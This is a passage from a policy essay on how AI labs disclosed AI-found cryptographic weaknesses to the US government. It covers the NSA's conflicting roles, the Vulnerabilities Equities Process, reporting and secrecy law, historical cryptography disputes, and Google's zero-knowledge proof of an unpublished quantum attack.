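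It isn't clear what a member who disagreed with the group could do. CIRG published its statement under the group's name, without saying who wrote it, how many members had seen the drafts or whether everyone agreed. When the group appeared, Otto noted that it had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. CIRG did not answer these questions in its first statement.

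In practice, CIRG members speak for themselves. Peikert's posts on 30 November sounded more uneasy than the group's statement, and nobody seems to have objected. But he was commenting on papers that were already public. A reviewer who thinks a lab is wrongly keeping a finding secret can't say so publicly without revealing that the finding exists. CIRG could partly solve this by publishing its embargo terms in advance, including a date after which reviewers may speak, and by publishing minority opinions alongside its statements, as courts do.

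Drake considers the November review a net positive. He says the organisers plan a second version of the group, ideally as an independent nonprofit. That would be a good time to write down rules on membership, funding and dissent.

So far, the only publicly known review of this kind covered a result that threatened nobody. The findings behind the December warning concern cryptography in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe consulting closely with the US government on what to disclose about them and when. They do not say in their joint statement whether outside cryptographers reviewed the findings.

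## Informing governments before the public

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses behind the December warning, and the public learned of them only when the government mentioned them. Telling the government first helps because a government can reach and persuade people that a company can't. It also gave early notice to the NSA, whose job is both to protect American secrets and to read other countries'.

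### What the companies disclosed, and to whom

In their only first-hand account, Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly". They give no dates and name no agency, so outsiders can't check how quickly they reported them.

The news article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" had been talking to the Trump administration since the summer. The companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not name any sources. The article describes a warning about progress rather than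 the handover of a finished result, and the two events may have happened months apart.

The government then asked the companies to stop. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who say that all three companies paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei is less sure that all of them did. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's instruction to its researchers was not purely the company's own idea. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and describes the companies' testing of models' cryptographic abilities as ongoing.

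The pauses are the best public evidence of when the NSA learned of the finding. One of Reuters' sources says Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and had lost nearly two months by 6 December. If the NSA asked for that pause because of the finding, it had known about it for seven or eight weeks when it warned the public. But the NSA may have been reacting to the companies' general progress, in which case the finding could have come later.

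It is also unclear how the companies passed on their findings. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. The labs found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so they could have reported them through that programme, but no public account confirms that they did.

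| Question | Public by 7 December | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who made disclosures? | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own account; Google too, according to VandeHei | Whether Google found a weakness or only reported progress |
| Who received them? | "The US government", according to the companies; the NSA and CAISI, according to VandeHei | Which agency received the findings first |
| When? | Talks began in the summer | The date of any finding or report |
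| What did they hand over? | Enough for the NSA to warn that systems in use are affected | Whether the government has the full methods |

On 2 December, the NSA named no companies and did not say whether the disclosures went beyond published work (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

### Why a lab would tell a government first

A lab has no list of the people who run payment networks, power stations and military radios. The US government owns some of these systems and regulates many others, so it can tell their operators what to replace without explaining why. It can also secretly warn other governments through intelligence channels, which a company can't easily do.

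The NSA can also check a result in secret, because it employs many mathematicians who already have security clearances. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. After the leaks from the review of Anthropic's lattice papers, a lab with a more dangerous result would have good reason to prefer reviewers who work in secure buildings. The NSA might also know whether a foreign intelligence service is already using the weakness.

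A government warning also carries more authority. Aaronson's post in November started arguments about whether he was right, but the NSA's warning a week later led to decisions. The eight technology companies that endorsed the NSA's guidance said they were working to help organisations and governments carry it out, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). The warning didn't prevent confusion, though. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat.

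Telling the government also lets a company share the responsibility, which may be part of the attraction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when". If the timing turns out to be wrong, OpenAI can point to the government's decision.

There is no public evidence so far that the NSA delayed the warning. VandeHei reports that the warning went public sooner than even the companies expected. But even a quick warning can leave out what the agency would most like to keep for itself.

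### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA sets cryptographic rules for national security systems, and it also intercepts and decodes foreign communications. During the Cold War these jobs rarely conflicted, because the Soviet military didn't use American cipher machines. Today an American bank and a foreign ministry may use the same elliptic curve in the same browser. If the NSA helps the bank replace the curve, the ministry will probably replace it too, and the agency will lose the chance to read the ministry's communications.

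A mathematical weakness is an especially tempting secret for an intelligence agency because it can stay useful after the public has moved to a safer system. A spy who exploits a software flaw usually has to find another once the vendor patches it. But a practical break of a key exchange would let an agency read traffic it had already recorded, however quickly everyone migrated. The NSA therefore has a reason to want the full method even if it supports migration.

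The NSA has a mixed record of disclosing software flaws. It reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after its tool for exploiting the flaw was stolen. In May 2017, criminals or a hostile state used the leaked tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. In January 2020, though, the NSA reported a flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, even though the flaw would have let a spy impersonate trusted websites and software makers.

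### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The VEP charter, which the White House published in November 2017, favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security reason to keep the flaw secret.

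The decisions belong to an Equities Review Board with representatives from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense, and it also runs the board's secretariat. The process works as follows:

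1. An agency that finds a flaw decides whether it qualifies. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known, and the charter counts a flaw as publicly known if the vendor already knows about it.
2. The agency sends the flaw to the secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or restricting it.
3. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. Any agency with an interest then has five business days to agree or object.
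4. If an agency objects, experts from the agencies involved meet within seven business days to look for an agreement. If they fail, the board decides, by vote if necessary, and an agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to inform the vendor within seven business days. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year.

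The members consider how widely people use the affected product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether anyone can fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. They also consider relations with other countries and the commercial interests of American companies.

Some flaws never reach the board because the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how large the exceptions are. In its first public count, for the 2023 financial year, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws, but it didn't say how many it had kept secret.

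The VEP may not cover a mathematical result that a company reports. The charter concerns flaws that the government discovers, and here the companies made the discovery. If they shared it under a confidentiality agreement, the exception for partners could apply. The charter also requires a flaw to be exploitable, which might exclude an attack that still takes too much computation to run. The last step of the process requires a vendor, and elliptic curves and RSA don't have one.

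One clause in the charter requires any agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it to the board. The agency with the strongest conflict of interest therefore handles submissions in the cases closest to this one. No agency has said publicly whether the board considered the December findings.

Even if the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) applied, its yearly review would be too slow for weaknesses that AI can find. Suppose, with invented figures, that five other groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding a given weakness in any three-month period. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a year is about 88%.

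The companies themselves are probably a better safeguard than the VEP. When the NSA finds a flaw on its own, it can keep the flaw secret without anyone outside government knowing. Here, researchers at two companies know what they reported and can see whether the government acts on it, though the strength of this safeguard depends on how free the companies are to speak.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the curve seeds

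Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with the NSA's backing. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the cryptographic keys made from it. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the two fixed elliptic curve points used in Dual_EC_DRBG could know a secret number connecting them. That person could then predict the generator's later output after seeing a little of it. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone had the number.

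The generator stayed in the standard for years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, pointed to a deliberate backdoor. NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening anything. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor. Few cryptographers would disagree, although nobody outside the agency has seen the secret number.

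Others can also take over a backdoor of this kind. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, which used the same kind of generator. The intruders had replaced one of the generator's points with their own so that they could decrypt customers' traffic.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a good reason for caution, because the NSA misused its position as an adviser to NIST, and a lab that goes to the NSA is relying on it in a similar role. It is not an exact precedent for the December disclosures, because the NSA planted that weakness itself, whereas the companies say the new ones have always existed.

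The history of another set of constants counts in the NSA's favour. NIST's elliptic curves, including P-256, come from starting values called seeds, which the NSA supplied. Cryptographers worried that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds came from. Solinas said he had hashed a humorous English message but could no longer remember the wording. In October 2023 Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could reconstruct how the seeds were generated.

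Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026. According to Cook, they showed that Solinas had chosen the seeds in good faith but misremembered the method, which used a date rather than a phrase. Valsorda checked the result and paid the bounty.

This is strong evidence because someone trying to cheat would have only about 36,500 dates in a century to choose from. If one curve in a billion had a secret weakness and the rest of the procedure were fixed, trying every date would give them about a 1 in 27,000 chance of finding a weak curve. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, although both need replacing with post-quantum schemes.

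The finding clears the NSA of rigging these curves, but it doesn't show whether the agency knows a method that works against elliptic curves in general.

In August 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms, kept the larger P-384, and advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves against spending much to do so. The agency cited progress in quantum computing, which threatens RSA as well as elliptic curves. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined several other explanations but did not determine which was correct.

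Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, conjectures that the NSA already knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves and that AI models have now found it again. Wang infers this mainly from which algorithms the NSA recommends, but the agency could have made the same choices just to get a larger safety margin. The government has also not said which algorithms the new findings affect.

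### Which other governments were told

The British government is the only foreign government publicly known to have learned of the discovery before or soon after it became public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical chief, would not name the affected algorithms. He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

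The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the risk was serious but not imminent or pervasive. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, though Whitehouse said such deadlines "aren't optional". He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

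Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This should reassure bank customers, but not foreign ministries, which have to worry about intelligence services. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so in Britain too the news went to an organisation that both protects communications and intercepts them.

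Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, announced a review of the RSA rumours. The simpler explanation is that it knew only the rumours, though it might have announced the review even after a secret briefing. Neither the companies' statement nor the accounts by Reuters and VandeHei mention any notice to Germany, France or the European Union. The EU's 2025 plan asks member states to move high-risk systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. A government that has not seen the findings can follow that plan, but it has to rely on Washington's assurance that the deadline is soon enough.

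China appears in these accounts only as a threat. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. China has required companies to report software flaws to its government within 48 hours since 2021, so a Chinese lab would probably also tell its own government first. If labs in both countries found the same weakness, each government might keep it secret to protect an advantage over the other, though neither would have one because both already knew about the weakness.

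### How widely to share a finding

The main argument for telling very few governments is that every recipient might leak the finding or use it. Use is harder to detect than a leak. If an intelligence service decrypts recorded traffic, the lab that supplied the method may never find out. Telling ten governments could give ten such services a means of attack, and a promise to use it only for defence would be almost impossible to check.

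One argument for wider notice is that people everywhere use the same schemes. American labs sell their models around the world, and their foreign customers need a warning as much as American ones do. Restricting the work to Americans would also be awkward inside the labs, which employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

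Secrecy also gains less time if other countries are close behind. Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that is right, Anthropic's pause had used up nearly two-thirds of the lead by early December. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not.

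A ministry planning a migration needs to know which systems to replace and by when, but not how the attack works. A lab could therefore share the method only with a few people who can check it, and send migration advice to many governments. Germany's BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, would be good agencies to start with, because they defend networks and do not collect foreign intelligence. Naming the affected scheme would still give other researchers a hint about where to look, so this approach works best when a replacement is ready and the recipients can act quickly.

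According to Geo News, the NSA has shared draft rules with AI companies and may require them to show it any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding. Early access is reasonable for an agency that can check the mathematics, but the NSA shouldn't be the only agency to get it. A lab could report to the civilian agency CISA on the same day and agree with both agencies on a date for telling allied governments. The NSA could still conduct its expert review, and an agency with no interest in reading foreign messages would know what the NSA had received.

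## What the law lets a government demand or forbid

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom clearly requires an AI company to report a cryptographic weakness that its model has found. As far as the public rules show, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell the US government about the weaknesses their models found. Governments have more power to stop a company from publishing, but in the US most of that power applies only if the company has applied for a patent, signed an agreement with the government or shared the work with foreigners. A company that only wants to publish a mathematical paper has strong constitutional protection there.

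### Duties to report

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Would an unpublished mathematical result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Nothing; internal teams and auditors report to the company's board | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
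| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | A "serious incident", such as a death or major damage to infrastructure | Not unless it leads to such harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting began in September 2026 | A flaw in a manufacturer's product that attackers are already using, within 24 hours | Not until attackers use it |

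The accord comes closest to describing what happened in December, but nobody can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. The controls cover cybersecurity risks, so news of a serious break should reach the board, but the accord doesn't require the board to pass it on. Trump called the commitments morally binding, and officials already treat them that way. According to Caputo and colleagues, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said on 5 December that it was critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord.

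SB 53 covers harm that has already happened and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Breaking RSA could easily cause the billion dollars of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. But the law's cyber category concerns a model that carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight. If thieves stole the method from a lab and used it themselves, the model would not have carried out the attack. The law's whistleblower protection depends on the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it might not protect an employee who spoke up because they thought the lab was hiding a dangerous break.

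The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. Providers of the most capable models must also assess risks that include help with cyberattacks. A lab would therefore have to tell the EU something about a model's cryptanalytic ability when it released that model in Europe. But the act largely exempts research and testing before release, which is when Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses.

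From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its own product to tell whoever maintains the component. A lab that sells an app containing an elliptic-curve library could arguably have to tell the library's maintainers about a weakness its AI finds in the underlying cryptography. However, the act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product, and a lawyer could argue that the library has none because it works as designed.

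Britain has no comparable duty for AI companies. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) points to the Investigatory Powers Act, which lets the British government require communications providers to build technical capabilities. That power is for getting access to messages and doesn't oblige a researcher to disclose a theorem.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has since preferred voluntary arrangements. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director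 of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

The order does not cover sharing what a model has already discovered. But an agency with a month's access to a model that can break a cryptographic scheme might find the break on its own. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order voluntary "in form" and notes how much institutional machinery it creates.

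### Patents and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid an inventor to publish. If a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention described in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can impose a secrecy order. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for two years. Thousands of these orders are in force. A lab can avoid them by not applying for a patent, and it would have little reason to apply, since American courts don't allow patents on abstract mathematics.

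Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. That doesn't cover a theorem that Claude finds on Anthropic's own computers and at Anthropic's expense. The main exception is nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about them as secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, and Congress has never passed an equivalent law for cryptography.

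The government can classify its own analysis of a finding, though, and it can ask people to sign secrecy agreements. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering a draft rule that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. Anyone who receives a clearance signs a secrecy agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. It took away his profits even though the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. A clearance rule would avoid most of the limits on classification because researchers would be bound by the agreements they had signed. Reuters could not establish how the NSA would enforce the rule, and noted that the US has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

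### Export controls

Export law is the most flexible of these powers. It covers cryptanalytic tools and the technical knowledge behind them. It also treats sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the US as an export (a "deemed export").

The Commerce Department's rules exempt published information, such as a paper that anyone can read, and drafts that authors intend to publish and send to foreign reviewers. The rules also exempt fundamental research, meaning work in science or mathematics that researchers normally share and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons.

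These exemptions leave a lab more restricted if it follows the NSA's advice to keep an attack secret than if it plans to publish. A mathematician who intends to publish an attack can discuss it with a colleague from Canada without a licence. If the mathematician's employer agrees to keep the attack secret, the exemption for fundamental research no longer applies, and the same conversation might need a licence unless another exception covers it.

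On 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to expand its control over AI models, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and says the requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ten days earlier, the executive order had said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The letter does not formally contradict the order, because Commerce relied on a different authority, which Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identifies as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

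The letter's legal basis was disputed. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the word "release" posed a problem for the letter. A model's answers are plainly released to the user, but the letter targeted the models themselves, and Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The government would have an easier case with an unpublished attack on a cryptographic scheme, because giving a foreign colleague the full method clearly releases it.

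No court ruled on the letter before Commerce withdrew it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the decision followed a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

### Prior restraint and *Bernstein*

The First Amendment limits bans on publication even where a statute seems to allow them. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Potter Stewart, who was in the majority, wrote that the government would have had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

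*Bernstein v. United States* is the case that fits cryptography best. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the trial judge held that source code is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. It found the licensing rules were a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and left applicants without a proper way to go to court.

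Bernstein's victory was incomplete because the appeals court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and a court eventually dismissed the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. A paper in English is more obviously speech than a program is, so a lab publishing mathematics would start with a stronger First Amendment argument than Bernstein had.

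The government's best precedent for blocking publication is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The order lasted about six months, until other publications printed similar material and the government gave up. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which has no cryptographic counterpart. A judge might nevertheless block publication of a practical attack on the encryption that banks use if it needs little computing power, because the damage could be immediate and irreparable. The government would have a very weak case for an injunction against publishing a finding that the companies and the agencies agree is no immediate threat.

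European law offers less protection against a ban, though EU and British export controls similarly exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Britain can also impose secrecy on patent applications.

### The conflicts of 1977 to 1999

American officials have tried most of these methods on cryptographers before. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that its conferences and journals might be breaking export law by spreading cryptographic research. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later concluded that the NSA had not prompted the letter. It alarmed the inventors of RSA, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who had offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. MIT held up thousands of copies while its lawyers considered the risk.

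At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers for two of his students because the university's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand prosecution. Nobody was prosecuted. MIT mailed copies of the RSA paper in December, and a journal published it in February 1978.

In April 1978 the government imposed formal secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who had built a voice scrambler with friends. Publicity did more than legal argument to get both orders lifted. The government lifted Davida's order in June, after his chancellor protested publicly. Nicolai, who had no university to support him, waited until October.

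The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Over the following years researchers submitted perhaps a couple of hundred papers, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few. The scheme did little harm to open research, but it is hard to show that it protected much, because researchers could publish over the NSA's objections and many cryptographers never took part.

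The NSA found a company easier to persuade. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's two students in 1977, after the NSA objected to it. The effort to keep the paper secret failed when the activist John Gilmore received a copy and posted it on the internet.

The disputes of the 1990s were mostly about strong encryption itself. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook in print, but not its source code on a floppy disk. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls while the government held a copy of the keys. Castro recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design and that the administration eventually abandoned the chip.

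Castro, who writes for a technology think tank in Washington, sees the NSA's new proposals as a renewal of that debate and argues that limits on research would leave Americans more exposed. The Clipper case supports part of this argument, since an outside researcher found a flaw that the government's designers had missed. But officials in the 1990s were mostly trying to keep other people from getting strong encryption. The NSA's new proposals concern attacks, and publishing an attack can hurt people who have not yet replaced the scheme. Meyer's letter and the secrecy orders are closer precedents, although they too concerned new ciphers more than ways of breaking old ones.

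### Two long silences

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and governments used for a quarter of a century. By 1974 its designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how differences between two messages affect their encrypted forms, and they strengthened DES against it. The NSA, which already knew the technique, asked IBM to keep it secret, and IBM agreed.

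The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered differential cryptanalysis independently and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the technique when it designed the Data Encryption Standard. He explained that publishing the standard's design principles would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

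The silence lasted 16 years and did DES's users little harm, because Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. It did harm others, such as the engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT who published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 without knowing about the technique. Biham and Shamir broke its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages. The secrecy also damaged trust, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen certain tables in DES. Cryptographers suspected a backdoor for years, but the tables actually made the cipher stronger.

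IBM's case is the nearest precedent for a company keeping a cryptanalytic discovery quiet at the NSA's request, but IBM could protect its own users before anyone adopted DES. The December findings by Anthropic and OpenAI are weaknesses in schemes already in wide use, so keeping the details secret leaves users exposed until they migrate.

Britain's GCHQ kept public-key cryptography, a defensive discovery, secret. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange now named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Diffie and Hellman published their method in 1976, and the inventors of RSA announced theirs in 1977.

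GCHQ was therefore less than four years ahead with Cocks's method and about two years ahead with Williamson's, and it seems to have made little use of either. But it didn't reveal the work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died and long after the secrecy had stopped protecting anything. The secrecy denied the three men public credit and Britain any chance of leading a new industry, while MIT patented RSA and licensed it to a company that RSA's inventors had founded.

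How long a secret lasts evidently varies widely. The IBM team's discovery stayed out of the open literature for 16 years, but few academics worked on ciphers then. Far more people are searching for weaknesses now, with far better tools.

### Why a company is easier to restrain

The academics of 1977 were hard to silence because there were many of them, they wanted to publish, and their universities defended them. An AI lab's researchers work for one employer that owns their results and decides what to release, so a government that wants to silence the leading American labs has to persuade only a few executives.

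The government can put considerable pressure on labs. A lab needs the government's goodwill to sell its models abroad and to employ foreign researchers, as Anthropic learned in June. The NSA's request that the labs pause their cryptographic research may have had no legal force, yet Geo News reports that Google's work practically stopped in November. OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". A company with that view is unlikely to challenge the government in court on First Amendment grounds.

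Unlike Davida and Bernstein, companies can afford years of litigation and can easily reach ministers and journalists. They also have commercial reasons to keep some results private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is silent because the government asked or because it prefers to be. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say in their joint statement whether they could have published over the government's objection, or whether they ever wanted to.

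If the NSA adopts its clearance rule, individual researchers will lose the freedom that academics had in the 1980s to ignore the voluntary review. Researchers who sign a secrecy agreement to work on cryptography at an AI lab will still be bound by it after they leave for a university.

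## Proving that a result exists while withholding the method

A lab that keeps an attack secret may still want people to defend against it, but banks and browser makers are reluctant to replace a cryptographic scheme on the basis of a claim they can't check. Google faced this problem at the end of March 2026, when it announced a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves on a quantum computer with fewer resources than earlier methods. It published a proof that the method existed but withheld the method.

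The announcement concerned an attack that would need a future quantum computer, and Bloomberg's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) noted that the researchers did not indicate that such a computer exists today. Google did not present the result as an AI discovery. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes personally finding the improvement about a year earlier while working on quantum algorithms at Google. But an AI lab could announce an unpublished attack in the same way.

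### Google's announcement

A quantum circuit is the list of operations that a quantum computer carries out. Researchers measure the resources it needs mainly in logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each built from many physical ones) and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two attacks on the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

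The same team had published its methods in full when it reduced the resources needed to attack RSA. This time, Gidney met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". If quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not yet have replaced their cryptography, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, the team published a proof and withheld the details. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to adopt the same approach.

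### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives an example in which a program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that someone ran the program correctly and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone can find two numbers that add up to 5, but if a program accepts only inputs that are very hard to find, the same kind of proof shows that somebody has found one.

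Google's secret input was its circuit. The program is public and does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint, and outputs it. This commits Google to one circuit, because anyone can compare the fingerprint with any circuit Google later publishes.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents.
3. It simulates the circuit on every test input and stops if an answer is wrong.
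4. It counts the qubits and operations and confirms that they are within the announced limits.

Google ran this program inside SP1, software that turns a record of a program's execution into a short proof. A checker runs a small verifier, which accepts or rejects the proof using the public outputs and a verification key that identifies the exact program Google used. The checker never receives the circuit and does not repeat the simulation.

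The test inputs come from the circuit so that Google could not pick ones that a faulty circuit gets right. A circuit that gave wrong answers 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, but only about a 1 in 2^130 chance of passing all 9,024. A cheat could change the faulty circuit slightly to get new tests, but would need about 2^130 attempts to pass. An error rate below 1% hardly matters, because the attack would still nearly always work.

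The checker learns that Google has a circuit of at most the stated size that passed the tests. The wording of the statement also reveals two features of the general design, but Babbush and colleagues say neither is surprising, since other recent work shares them.

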